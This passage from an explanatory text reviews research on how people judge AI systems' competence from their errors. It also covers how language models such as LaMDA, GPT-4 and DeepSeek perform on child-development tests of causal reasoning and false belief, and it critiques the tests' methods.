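Participants then learned how ChatGPT had done on one problem and revised their prediction for a second, which was always hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that a success on one of the problems hardest for people raised confidence about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest, and that a failure on an easy problem lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Given ChatGPT's actual record, the difficulty of the first problem should have made no difference. Someone who saw ChatGPT fail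 at grade-school arithmetic could wrongly give up on it for high school problems.

### Morgan and the black box

More experience might correct these mistakes, so Dreyfuss and Raux had participants choose between a person and an AI for 60 problems, showing them the result each time. People got 78 percent of the easy problems right and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI got 66 percent of both. Participants then assigned a final 10 easy and 10 hard problems to a person or the AI. Using people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones would give 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for using only the AI and 10.1 for using only people. Trusting the AI too little could therefore lose more right answers than trusting it too much.

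In a sample of 117 people, 34 percent assigned the AI everything when Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a humanlike assistant named Morgan. When they called it a "black box" and removed the human touches, 15 percent did, and the share who chose the best plan rose from 55 to 73 percent. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box version also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it didn't increase the share who chose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that those participants had misjudged which problems people found hard, so for the later sample they labeled the problems as grade school or high school level.

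Presenting a language model as humanlike can also change what people believe about its mind without changing how much they rely on its answers. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) showed participants short videos about language models and asked them to rate the models on 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions and remembering things. People who watched a video presenting the models as companions gave an average rating of 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. In a follow-up with 604 people, the videos again affected these beliefs but had no detectable effect on overall reliance on a model's answers to factual questions.

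### A parenting chatbot's wrong answers

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer in a collection that people have checked, so its mistakes are usually good answers to the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is useless, but a person might misunderstand the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless, but a person would be much less likely to give it.

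The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three helpful exchanges with Dewey, followed by two failures. Half saw failures that a reasonable person might have made, and half saw strange ones, though other parents had rated both sets equally useless. Confidence in Dewey fell 80 percent more after the strange failures. When offered a link to either Dewey or parenting articles, 39 percent of the strange-failure group chose Dewey, compared with 49 percent of the other group. Over the next three weeks, about 6 people in the strange-failure group (1.3 percent) and about 15 in the other group (3.3 percent) used Dewey. These numbers are small, so the difference in later use is less certain than the difference in choices.

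Fluent answers can make people expect too much of a model, but in this case strange mistakes led parents to turn down Dewey, a chatbot that usually gave useful advice. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that these mistakes were weak evidence of how often Dewey would help, because it didn't match questions to answers by what a person would consider similar. The parents had no way to know that. Dreyfuss and Raux don't insist that projecting human performance onto an AI is an error, since someone who knows little about the AI may have no better guide.

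### Do these findings hold for newer models?

The models in both studies date from 2023 and early 2024, and participants saw selected answers instead of asking their own questions. Follow-up questions might correct a mistaken impression, or strengthen it if a person keeps asking questions the model handles well. People may also have learned more about AI since then. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Rambachan suggests that people may get better at predicting models by using them.

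People may form an opinion of a whole AI system after seeing a dozen answers, although Vafa and colleagues found that most single answers don't change people's beliefs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people each complete 30 trials with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. For every 10 extra points of confidence in the AI at the end of one task, people began the next with 3 to 4 points more, even though the AI's accuracy differed from task to task. Within a task, they adjusted their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence justified.

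One AI system's error can make people doubt other systems too. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports four experiments in which people generalized more widely from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. Participants seemed to see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes.

A newer study, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), had mixed results on whether mistakes on easy tasks damage trust more than mistakes on hard ones. Its 577 participants saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. People who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who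 saw errors on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Easy errors did have a small effect on how useful people said they expected AI to be.

The errors in this experiment followed a simple pattern, which may explain the result. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people might accept a tool that fails in unhumanlike ways if they can predict when it will fail. For example, people don't distrust a calculator's arithmetic because it can't hold a conversation.

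Because the experiments by Biswas and Anthis used controlled errors, they tested how people reason, not whether that reasoning works for current models. That depends on whether the things that are hard for models still differ from those that are hard for people, and the evidence from 2026 is divided. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with recent models on everyday reasoning. Across categories of questions, the accuracy of one of Google's Gemma 4 models correlated with human accuracy at 0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so someone who expected the model to do worse where people did would have been largely right.

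By contrast, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that the difficulty of questions for students and their predicted difficulty for GPT-OSS became less alike as the model reasoned more. GPT-OSS is an OpenAI model that can reason for longer or shorter before answering. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) goes further and argues that our intuitions about how AI performance carries over from task to task are "dramatically off the mark." How well human difficulty predicts model difficulty may thus depend on the model and the subject.

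Better models can also make people's expectations more accurate without any change in how people reason. If Model B learned to answer 95 of the 100 single-variable calculus questions, a user who gave it all 300 questions would get correct answers to 98 percent of them. Assuming it was good at math would then do little harm unless one of the five remaining mistakes was serious. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that AI that is very good on average can still be hard to use well when people can't tell where it will fail.

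## Twelve child-development experiments given to LaMDA

To choose the twelve experiments for LaMDA, Kosoy and colleagues looked for classic studies that other researchers had replicated and literature reviews cited heavily. They sorted the twelve into four domains: perception, social and moral understanding, causal reasoning, and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe, want and know.

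The version of LaMDA that Kosoy's group tested was one of only two that researchers could use in published work, and Google already had a newer one. Google had not trained the tested version with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the group considered an advantage over models such as GPT-4. This method rewards a model for answers people prefer, and the group feared it would remove revealing mistakes.

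### From the laboratory to a text prompt

Kosoy and colleagues copied what the original researchers had said to children, with small changes, and described puppet shows and other scenes in prose. Many infant studies contain no questions to copy, because babies can't answer them. Researchers instead note which of two toys a baby reaches for, or time how long the baby looks at an event, assuming that babies look longer at what they didn't expect. Kosoy's group replaced these measures with written questions, such as whether a car still exists after it drives behind a curtain.

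They ran each experiment ten times because a language model's answer to the same question can vary. Two of the authors and two coders from outside the project scored the answers. The scorers mostly agreed, with kappa values between 0.872 and 0.937, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Each run earned a score from 0 to 5:

| Score | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | All correct, as good as a child's |
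| 4 | 75 to 99 percent correct |
| 3 | 50 to 74 percent correct |
| 2 | 25 to 49 percent correct |
| 1 | Humanlike, but less than 25 percent correct |
| 0 | Irrelevant, made up, or wrong on a control question |

A control question checks that the participant has followed the story. In a false-belief task, for example, someone moves a character's toy while she is away, and the child is asked where the character thinks it is. The answer means little if the child has lost track of where the toy really is, so researchers ask that too. LaMDA scored 0 whenever it failed a control question, regardless of its other answers.

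These were the average scores, with a range where an experiment had more than one version:

| Domain and average | Task | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social and moral, 4.33 | Choose between a helper and a hinderer | 5.00 |
| | Offer help to those who need it | 3.62–4.28 |
| Perception, 2.91 | Recognize an irrational way of reaching a goal | 4.20 |
| | Say whether a hidden car still exists | 3.92 |
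| | Predict which object a person will reach for after the objects trade places | 1.98 |
| | Keep count of birds flying behind a curtain | 1.64 |
| Theory of mind, 2.86 | Say where a character thinks her moved toy is | 3.74 |
| | Say what someone expects in a candy box that holds pencils | 3.66 |
| | Answer altered false-belief stories | 2.10–2.78 |
| Causal reasoning, 1.34 | Work out how two gears are connected | 2.02–3.42 |
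| | Identify the objects that set off a machine | 0.98–1.06 |
| | Work out whether a machine needs one object or several | 0.44–1.12 |

LaMDA's strengths didn't follow the order in which children develop these abilities. It did much better on the story of the moved toy, which children master at four or five, than on the birds, a task based on a study of five-month-olds. Kosoy and colleagues suggested that people pass on social and moral knowledge through language, so a model can learn it from text, whereas causal reasoning may require exploring the real world.

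### New names for old tests

In trial runs, LaMDA had cited published papers about the experiments, so its answers might have come from those papers too. Kosoy and colleagues therefore changed names, objects and colors in the experiments. They turned the "Sally-Anne" task, the best-known false-belief story, into "Rose-Eliza," and in another experiment they replaced the word "blicket" with "zerpda." Alison Gopnik and David Sobel had introduced "blicket" in a 2000 study because no child would have heard it before, but it has since become common in the research literature.

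Changing the names in a test item doesn't necessarily stop a model from using memorized text. Ivanova (2023), in *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models*, advises researchers not to rely on minor changes to famous test items. One such item reads, "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small," and asks what is too small. If a researcher changes "trophy" to "prize," a model may still get the answer from an association between words.

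The Rose-Eliza story has this weakness because its plot is the same as Sally-Anne's, and the right answer is always the place where the character left the toy. A model could learn that pattern from published versions of the story and apply it to any pair of names.

A blicket task is harder to answer from memory, with or without a new name, because the researcher can make any of the objects the cause. The answer isn't in any published paper, so the model has to use the evidence in the trial to work out which object will light up the machine.

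An invented word can also cause errors. When Kosoy and colleagues asked LaMDA which objects were zerpdas, it confidently identified the zerpda as a bright blue wig. LaMDA may have failed to follow the evidence about the machine, or the strange word may have caused the mistake. Running the same task with an ordinary phrase, such as "special block," would have helped separate these explanations.

### How gears and blickets test causal reasoning

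The gear task comes from a 2007 study of preschoolers by Laura Schulz, Gopnik and Clark Glymour. To see how it works, imagine a toy with a switch and two removable gears, A and B. When both gears are on the toy and someone flips the switch, both spin. At least four arrangements could produce this:

| How the toy works | Both gears on | Only A on | Only B on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A turns B | Both spin | A spins | B doesn't spin |
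| B turns A | Both spin | A doesn't spin | B spins |
| The switch turns each gear separately | Both spin | A spins | B spins |
| Each gear needs the other | Both spin | A doesn't spin | B doesn't spin |

Watching the complete toy can't settle which arrangement is the real one, but removing one gear at a time can.

People more often see one thing move another than two parts that each need the other. A learner who ignored the evidence and assumed that gear A turns gear B would be right whenever the toy worked that way, so a correct answer in that case is a poor test of whether the learner used the evidence. If each gear needs the other, that assumption is wrong, and the learner has to use the evidence to answer correctly.

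Kosoy and colleagues gave LaMDA both kinds of toy. It scored 3.42 when gear A pushed gear B and 2.02 when the gears pushed each other. The children in the original study followed the evidence and inferred the unusual arrangement as readily as the common one. We would expect LaMDA's drop from a system that relies on familiar causal patterns. But the unusual arrangement is also more complicated, and we can't tell from ten runs of each version which difference mattered.

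The blicket detector is a machine that lights up or plays music when objects called blickets are placed on it. Nobody can tell which objects are blickets by looking. Suppose object A lights the machine by itself, object B doesn't, and the two together light it twice. B was on the machine for two of the three times it lit up, so a learner who only tracked which objects were present when it lit up might suspect that B is a blicket. A learner looking for causes would notice that the light never depended on B.

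The machine can follow an "or" rule, where any one blicket is enough to activate it, or an "and" rule, where all the blickets have to be on it together. In a 2014 experiment, Christopher Lucas and colleagues tested whether people could learn the rule from one set of objects and apply it to another. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the experiment into text for language models in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*.

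The model first reads about three objects. In the "or" version, two of them light the machine by themselves. In the "and" version, none does, and only one of the three possible pairs works. The model then reads about three new objects on the same machine:

| On the machine | Light |
| --- | --- |
| A, on four occasions | Off |
| B | Off |
| A and C | On |
| A, B and C | On |

Nobody tries C by itself, so C might be the only blicket, or A and C might both be blickets that light the machine only when they are together. The new evidence fits both explanations, so choosing between them requires the earlier evidence. Someone who has learned that this machine follows an "and" rule should call A a blicket, even though A failed to light the machine four times.

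Four-year-olds usually adopt the "and" rule when the evidence supports it, but adults tend to stick with the "or" rule. Success on the task therefore doesn't closely track general intelligence or education, and a model that fails may be making the same mistake most of its users would make.

### What LaMDA's scores can support

Kosoy and colleagues describe LaMDA's perception and theory-of-mind scores as "at chance," meaning that it did no better than guessing. But the score a guesser would get on their scale differs from task to task. On one question with two possible answers, a guesser would get a 5 half the time and a 1 half the time, averaging 3. If the task also had a control question with two possible answers, the guesser would fail it half the time and get a 0, which would lower the average to 1.5.

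The labels don't fit the scores, either. The researchers call LaMDA's 3.74 on the Sally-Anne task "at chance" but its 3.62 on one of the helping tasks "above chance." If the Sally-Anne task offered two places to look and a control question, 3.74 would be far better than guessing. The four perception scores average 2.91, but two are around 4 and two are below 2, which looks more like success on some tasks and failure on others than like guessing.

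The theory-of-mind average counts the psychologist Tomer Ullman's four altered stories as four separate entries. If the three experiments in this domain counted equally, the average would rise from 2.86 to about 3.3. Causal reasoning would still be LaMDA's worst domain and social and moral understanding its best.

LaMDA scored lower on the blicket tasks than a child pointing at objects at random would have. A relevant but wrong answer was worth 1, so an average of 0.44 means that over half of its responses were irrelevant, made up or wrong on a control question. LaMDA often replied with links to odd websites. These results show that LaMDA couldn't do the task as presented, but we can't infer much from them about how it reasons about causes, because it usually didn't get as far as choosing one.

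Turning infant studies into questions also changed what they tested. A baby who expects a hidden car to reappear has to keep track of the car without being told anything about it. LaMDA only had to answer whether cars exist behind curtains, which people take for granted in much ordinary writing. Its score of 3.92 is evidence that it could usually state a fact about objects, which isn't what the infant study measured. The change may have made other tasks harder, such as the counting task, where LaMDA had to give the final count of birds in words. Babies in the original study never had to state a number.

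The helping tasks show why a control is useful. They were inspired by a study by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, in which toddlers deciding whether to help an adult took into account whether the adult had dropped something by accident or on purpose. LaMDA scored well because it often offered to help, but it sometimes did so even when the person had dropped the object deliberately. A model that always offered help would respond correctly to every accident, so only the deliberate drops could reveal that habit.

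### Helpers, hinderers and a disputed finding

LaMDA's only perfect score was on the helper and hinderer task. In this task, one character helps another toward a goal and a third gets in the way. LaMDA answered every time that it would rather engage with the helper. Kosoy and colleagues compared this with the preference for helpers that Kiley Hamlin and her colleagues had reported in infants.

That preference may not be a dependable standard. Damian Scarf and colleagues attributed the babies' choices in Hamlin's hill experiment to the climber's bouncing, an explanation she disputed. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) tested 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months after getting detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. Sixteen reached for the helper, the number expected by chance.

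A sample of 32 could easily miss a modest preference. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024), a much larger replication across 37 laboratories, didn't find a significant preference either. This is strong evidence against a large, easily produced effect in the hill task, but the effect could be smaller, or babies could show a preference in other ways.

*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* describes one such result. The researchers used a scene about a ball instead of a hill, and measured how long babies looked at each character instead of which one they reached for. The 11-month-olds looked longer at the helper. The researchers suggest that the ball scene may produce a larger effect, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. Both explanations are plausible, but they also mean that whether infants appear to prefer helpers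 currently depends on the scene and the measure used.

Even if babies do prefer helpers, LaMDA's perfect score wouldn't show that it shares their ability. The baby watches a wooden shape move up and down a slope and has to work out that it is trying to reach the top before seeing another shape's push as help. The written version tells LaMDA the goal and describes who assisted and who interfered. LaMDA only has to choose between someone who was helpful and someone who was not, and text written by people overwhelmingly favors the helpful one.

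A better written test would make that association lead to the wrong answer. For example, one character could help a thief climb through a window while another blocks the way. A model that always favors the helper would choose the thief's accomplice. This test would measure something more complicated than the infant preference, but a correct answer would at least depend on what the help was for.

Kosoy and colleagues conclude that the core of social and moral understanding may be discoverable through language. They also give a narrower explanation that fits their data, which is that LaMDA did well when people had already written down the knowledge it needed and badly when it had to draw a conclusion from new evidence. The social tasks mostly asked for familiar knowledge and the causal tasks mostly supplied new evidence, so differences in LaMDA's performance between them can't show that social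 understanding is easier to learn from text. A fair comparison would need social tasks with unfamiliar rules and causal tasks about familiar machines.

### Whether a children's test measures the same thing in a model

A test that works on children may not work on software. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about the Sally-Anne test. Psychologists designed such tasks to detect a milestone in children's development, not to measure everything that theory of mind covers. One review found 220 tasks and measures used to study theory of mind, covering several abilities besides understanding false beliefs, such as working out what someone intends or knows.

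A psychologist can use a short test with a child because abilities tend to come in groups. If children who pass Sally-Anne can usually do several related things, a pass suggests that a child can do those things too. Ying and colleagues point out that researchers haven't established whether abilities group together the same way in models, or whether human concepts such as theory of mind apply to models at all. LaMDA's scores are a small reason for doubt, because it did fairly well on two standard false-belief tasks and worse on all four altered ones.

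Kosoy and colleagues say they were asking whether LaMDA's responses resembled a child's, not trying to determine its intelligence or understanding. That is a reasonable way to describe the scores. But they also suggest which kinds of knowledge a model can learn from language, and that conclusion depends on whether the tasks measure that knowledge.

GX-Chen and colleagues offer a better defense of the blicket task. The task has an objectively correct answer, and researchers can calculate how informative each possible test of the machine would be. They can therefore assess a model's performance without assuming that its mind works like a child's. GX-Chen's group accepts that similar behavior in people and models doesn't imply similar mechanisms. The defense works for gears and blickets, where the machine's behavior determines the correct answer, but not for the helper task, because a preference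 can't be correct or incorrect in the same way.

Tasks from developmental psychology are also useful because they come with controls. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), a set of such tasks for small language models trained on child-friendly text, argues that they often separate reasoning from other demands, such as interpreting what the questioner means. But psychologists designed the controls to rule out alternative explanations of children's behavior, and models may take shortcuts that no child would.

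The trophy and suitcase question comes from a set called the Winograd Schema Challenge. By 2020 language models were answering over 90 percent of its questions correctly. Then, as Ivanova recounts, Yanai Elazar and colleagues added a control that suits language models, though nobody would think to use it with a child. They removed the first half of the sentences, leaving only fragments such as "because it's too small." A person couldn't tell from these whether the answer was the trophy or the suitcase. The models still chose the expected answer more often than chance, so they had been getting some help from associations between words.

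Rewording a test also makes it a new test for people. Ivanova recommends giving people the exact items and instructions that a model receives. When Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine widely used AI tests of social and commonsense judgment, the participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7 percent of the time on average. In a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45 percent of the time, less than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

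Kosoy and colleagues didn't test children on their written versions of the experiments, so they had to compare LaMDA with children who had seen toys and puppets. A five-month-old couldn't have followed a story about birds, but four-year-olds could have listened to the gear and zerpda stories. If many of them had been confused, LaMDA's low scores would have meant less.

The objection to children's tests is therefore weakest for a causal puzzle that has a known answer, includes a variety of causes, and controls for the shortcuts a model might take. Ying and colleagues themselves want researchers to keep using psychological tests as inspiration for richer tasks.

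### Blicket tests since LaMDA

In 2025, GX-Chen and colleagues had language models run their own experiments, whereas LaMDA was given descriptions of other people's. In a text game, each model could put objects on a machine or take them off and see whether the light came on. Two of the four or eight objects were blickets, and the model had up to 32 steps before it had to identify them. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and several smaller ones.

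These models could play the game, whereas LaMDA had responded with web links. They did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with "and" machines than with "or" machines. The "and" rule could be found in the time allowed, since a simple program that always took the most informative next step found every blicket under both rules. With eight objects, it needed about 13 steps for "and" machines and 15 for "or" machines.

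A model could fail this game by running poor experiments or by misreading good ones. To separate the two, GX-Chen's group gave each model the complete record of the program's well-chosen steps. All the models improved on the "and" machines, so poor experiments had been part of the problem. But only DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reached near-perfect accuracy, even though the record contained everything the models needed.

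DeepSeek-R1 made a mistake in one of its games, in which objects 5 and 7 were the blickets. It put seven objects on the machine one at a time, and the light came on when it added object 7 and went off when it removed it. The model concluded that 7 was the only blicket. But object 5 was also on the machine whenever the light was on, so both might have been required. The model had assumed a single cause, the same assumption that would mislead someone about the gears. GX-Chen and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

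They also gave models the version with three new objects and an uncertain cause. Most models favored the "or" rule even after being given evidence for "and," as adults do and four-year-olds don't. GX-Chen's group suspect that the models learned this bias from text written by adults, but haven't tested this. The similarity to adults may be limited to this kind of task. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on 11 judgments about effects with two possible causes, and most of the models did not show the typical human biases.

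The bias toward "or" was fairly easy to reduce. GX-Chen's group had the models list a variety of possible explanations, treat them all as equally likely, and then choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. When the list was long enough, the models did as well with "and" machines as with "or" machines. Evidently they could use evidence for an "and" rule once they had listed that rule as a possibility, so they were more capable than their earlier failures suggested.

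GX-Chen's group kept the word "blicket," so the models may have recognized the test from their training data. General knowledge of the research should have helped them, since papers on it explain that people overlook the "and" rule. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of puzzles for training reasoning models, includes one about "Blicket experiments" in which a single object can set off a detector. Training on many such puzzles could instead bias a model toward single-cause explanations, but there is no evidence that any of the tested models trained on this collection.

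*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models in the same setting, using a new word, "nexiom." Each machine had four objects, and participants could try any combination until they were ready to name the exact set of nexioms and choose the rule. There are 32 possible combinations of objects and rule, so guessing would be fully correct about 3 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of adults, or of a model's trials, with fully correct answers.

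| | "And" machines | "Or" machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 67 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 79 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 75 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4 | 46 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult with both rules. Samiei and colleagues defined the top human performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. They emphasize that even strong models generally remained below this group on "and" machines, but a fairer reason for caution is that each model's 24 trials per rule were six puzzles repeated four times with its randomness set to zero, so they are weaker evidence than 24 different puzzles would be.

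The same study showed that adults are better at "and" rules than they had seemed in earlier experiments, in which they only watched. Besides the 102 adults who explored for themselves, another 102 watched a replay of someone else's tests. On "and" machines, 69 percent of the explorers identified the right objects, compared with 45 percent of the watchers, although both groups saw the same evidence. A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of another person's, and only 12 percent of them were right.

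People and models both needed more tests for "and" machines than for "or" machines. Adults tended to start by testing one object at a time, which quickly identifies the causes on an "or" machine but never lights an "and" machine. Successful adults averaged 11.2 tests on "and" machines and GPT-5 averaged 10.4, so GPT-5 wasn't succeeding by trying every possibility.

These results weaken Kosoy and colleagues' suggestion that a model can't learn this kind of causal reasoning without exploring the real world. Without ever handling a toy, GPT-5 worked out an unusual causal rule from new evidence in 22 of 24 trials. But it could choose its own tests, which LaMDA mostly could not, and its developers had trained it to reason through problems as well as to predict text. Text prediction alone may still not be enough, since *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes that earlier models,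 GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, couldn't work out causal structure from observations either.

DeepSeek Reasoner's results show most clearly why the unusual "and" rule should be included. It solved all 24 trials on "or" machines but only 8 of 24 on "and" machines. A researcher who had used only "or" machines would have rated it equal to GPT-5 and better than the adults.

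## False-belief stories and their small alterations

A test that uses stories about belief should include some in which the character is right, just as a blicket test should include "and" machines. If the character is mistaken in every story, a model can pass by assuming that characters are always mistaken, without working out what any of them believes.

Psychologists mostly use two kinds of false-belief story. One is the unexpected transfer task, such as Sally-Anne, in which a toy is moved. The other is the unexpected contents task, such as the candy box full of pencils, in which the child learns what a container really holds and then says what a newcomer will think is in it. Until about age four or five, children often answer with what they know themselves.

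### A cat, a basket and a box

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) uses a transfer story about a cat. John puts the cat in a basket and leaves for school. While he is gone, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat.

John will look in the basket, but a model could give that answer for several reasons. The table shows the answers that different strategies would produce for this story and three variations. Two of the variations are true-belief controls, in which John isn't mistaken. In the third, the reversed version, the cat starts in the box and Mark moves it to the basket while John is away.

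| Strategy | John is away for the move | John watches the move | Mark takes the cat out but puts it back | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work out what John believes | Basket | Box | Basket | Box |
| Say where the cat is | Box (wrong) | Box | Basket | Basket (wrong) |
| Say where John put the cat | Basket | Basket (wrong) | Basket | Box |
| Assume that John is mistaken | Basket | Basket (wrong) | Box (wrong) | Box |
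| Always say "basket" | Basket | Basket (wrong) | Basket | Basket (wrong) |

A model could still get all four right by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. In another of Kosinski's controls, this rule gives the wrong answer. Mark phones John to say that the cat is now in the box, and John believes him. John last saw the cat in the basket, but he should now look in the box.

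### Forty new tasks

A research assistant who didn't know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021. The models' training text came from before September 2021, so the models could not have memorized these stories, though that text probably included others with the same plot.

Kosinski used 20 transfer tasks and 20 contents tasks. Each task consisted of a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four. After each story, the model completed one sentence about the facts and another about the character's belief. It had to complete all 16 sentences correctly to get credit for the task. Someone guessing between two answers would solve about one task in 65,000. A model that got 90 percent of the sentences right, with its mistakes scattered at random, would solve about 19 percent of the tasks.

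GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, including 90 percent of the contents tasks and 60 percent of the transfer tasks. The next-best models, both from OpenAI, solved 20 percent, and the oldest and smallest solved none. Kosinski compared these scores with children's averages from 178 earlier studies. GPT-4 matched six-year-olds, and the next-best models scored below three-year-olds. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of the models' improving language skills. The published version of *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) reports the same scores.

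The comparison with children is loose, because studies of children rarely use such strict scoring. The scoring also greatly affected one model's results. In the first version of the paper, which had no true-belief controls, an OpenAI model from November 2022 solved 90 percent of the tasks. Kosinski compared the best performance in that version with that of nine-year-olds. After he revised the stories in response to reviewers, the same model solved 60 percent. When he added the controls, it solved 20 percent. GPT-4 fell only from 95 to 75 percent, so its success depended much less on characters always having false beliefs.

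Kosinski also showed GPT-4, one sentence at a time, a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate." After reading only that the bag was full of popcorn, GPT-4 predicted that Sam would tell a friend about popcorn. Its prediction shifted toward chocolate when it read about the label, and it predicted chocolate with certainty when it read that Sam didn't look inside. A model that tracked Sam's belief would behave this way, but so might one that had learned how such stories usually go.

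Scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.98 across the 11 models, which Kosinski took as a sign that a single ability was behind both. But the models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and almost any two language tests would correlate about as strongly over that range. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, asked for further tests to rule out learned associations. They suggested building the case gradually from several kinds of evidence, as researchers do with animals.

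### Ullman's eight changes

Tomer Ullman, who wrote the altered stories that Kosoy's group gave to LaMDA, responded to the first version of Kosinski's paper with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023). He took two of Kosinski's stories and made four small changes to each that should have changed the answer. He then gave the altered stories to the November 2022 model, which he calls GPT-3.5. The table shows how likely the model was to give the original story's correct answer.

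| Story | Change | Original answer, now wrong | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and Sam believes it | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
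| Cat | The containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John thinks it is on the first one | 97% |
| Cat | Mark tells John he is going to move the cat | John thinks it is in the first one | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the first one | 99% |

The last change is the most revealing because a model that had learned to name the first container would give the same answer for Mark as for John. A model that tracked what each character knows would answer the question about Mark at least as accurately as the one about John.

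The model's answers could also depend on the wording of the question and even on spacing. In the transparent-bag story, it was 95 percent likely to say that Sam "believes" the bag is full of chocolate. But when it had to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, it favored the correct answer, popcorn, at 58 percent. Ullman first reported that the model got this completion wrong too, then found that an accidental double space in his prompt had made chocolate the more likely answer.

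Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 multiplication problems such as 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its score is over 99 percent, but it has probably memorized the easy answers instead of learning to multiply.

Kosinski replied that Ullman had chosen only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures don't show how often a model fails. That is true, but Ullman didn't need a failure rate to show that GPT-3.5's success was fragile. Kosinski's stronger objection was that the model could have failed for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Underprivileged children, he noted, missed an intelligence-test question because they didn't know the word "regatta." GPT-3.5 might similarly not have understood "transparent."

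### Looking and recognizing

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) tested explanations of this kind by adding to the story the steps that might be missing. In one of its 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam." She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to name the food she loves eating. The right answer is ice cream, because she can see it.

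They gave each version of each story to GPT-4 and to a later GPT-3.5 model 20 times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing between the two foods would give 50%.

| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The container is "transparent" | 22 | 20 |
| The container is "see-through" | 19 | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19 | 20 |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 37 | 40 |
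| She looks at it and recognizes what it says | – | 27 |
| She looks at it and visualizes what is inside | – | 56 |
| She looks at it and recognizes what is inside | 54 | 90 |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so Kosinski's suggestion doesn't explain these failures. GPT-4 improved greatly only when the story said that Anna recognized what was inside. The extra words alone can't account for this, because GPT-4 did poorly when an equally long sentence said that she recognized what was on the label. Mentioning a different mental activity, visualizing, helped less.

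Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, interpret these results as evidence that the models lacked knowledge of the world, since they have never seen a transparent bag, and not that they had trouble representing beliefs. But the sentence that helped most was about what Anna knew, and the sentences about the container didn't help at all. Pi and colleagues point out that inferring what someone recognizes from what they look at is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. If so, they identified the part that was failing, and GPT-4 still lacked a reliable theory of mind.

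The results also make it unlikely that GPT-4 was only matching stories to familiar ones. The wording that raised its score to 90 percent was no closer to the standard story than the wording it had failed on. In Kosinski's control, where Sam opens the bag and looks inside, GPT-4 correctly answered "popcorn" 88.5 percent of the time. In some stories, it could evidently infer what a character knew from what the character had seen, but not when it first had to infer from the container's transparency that the character had seen the contents.

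### People make mistakes too

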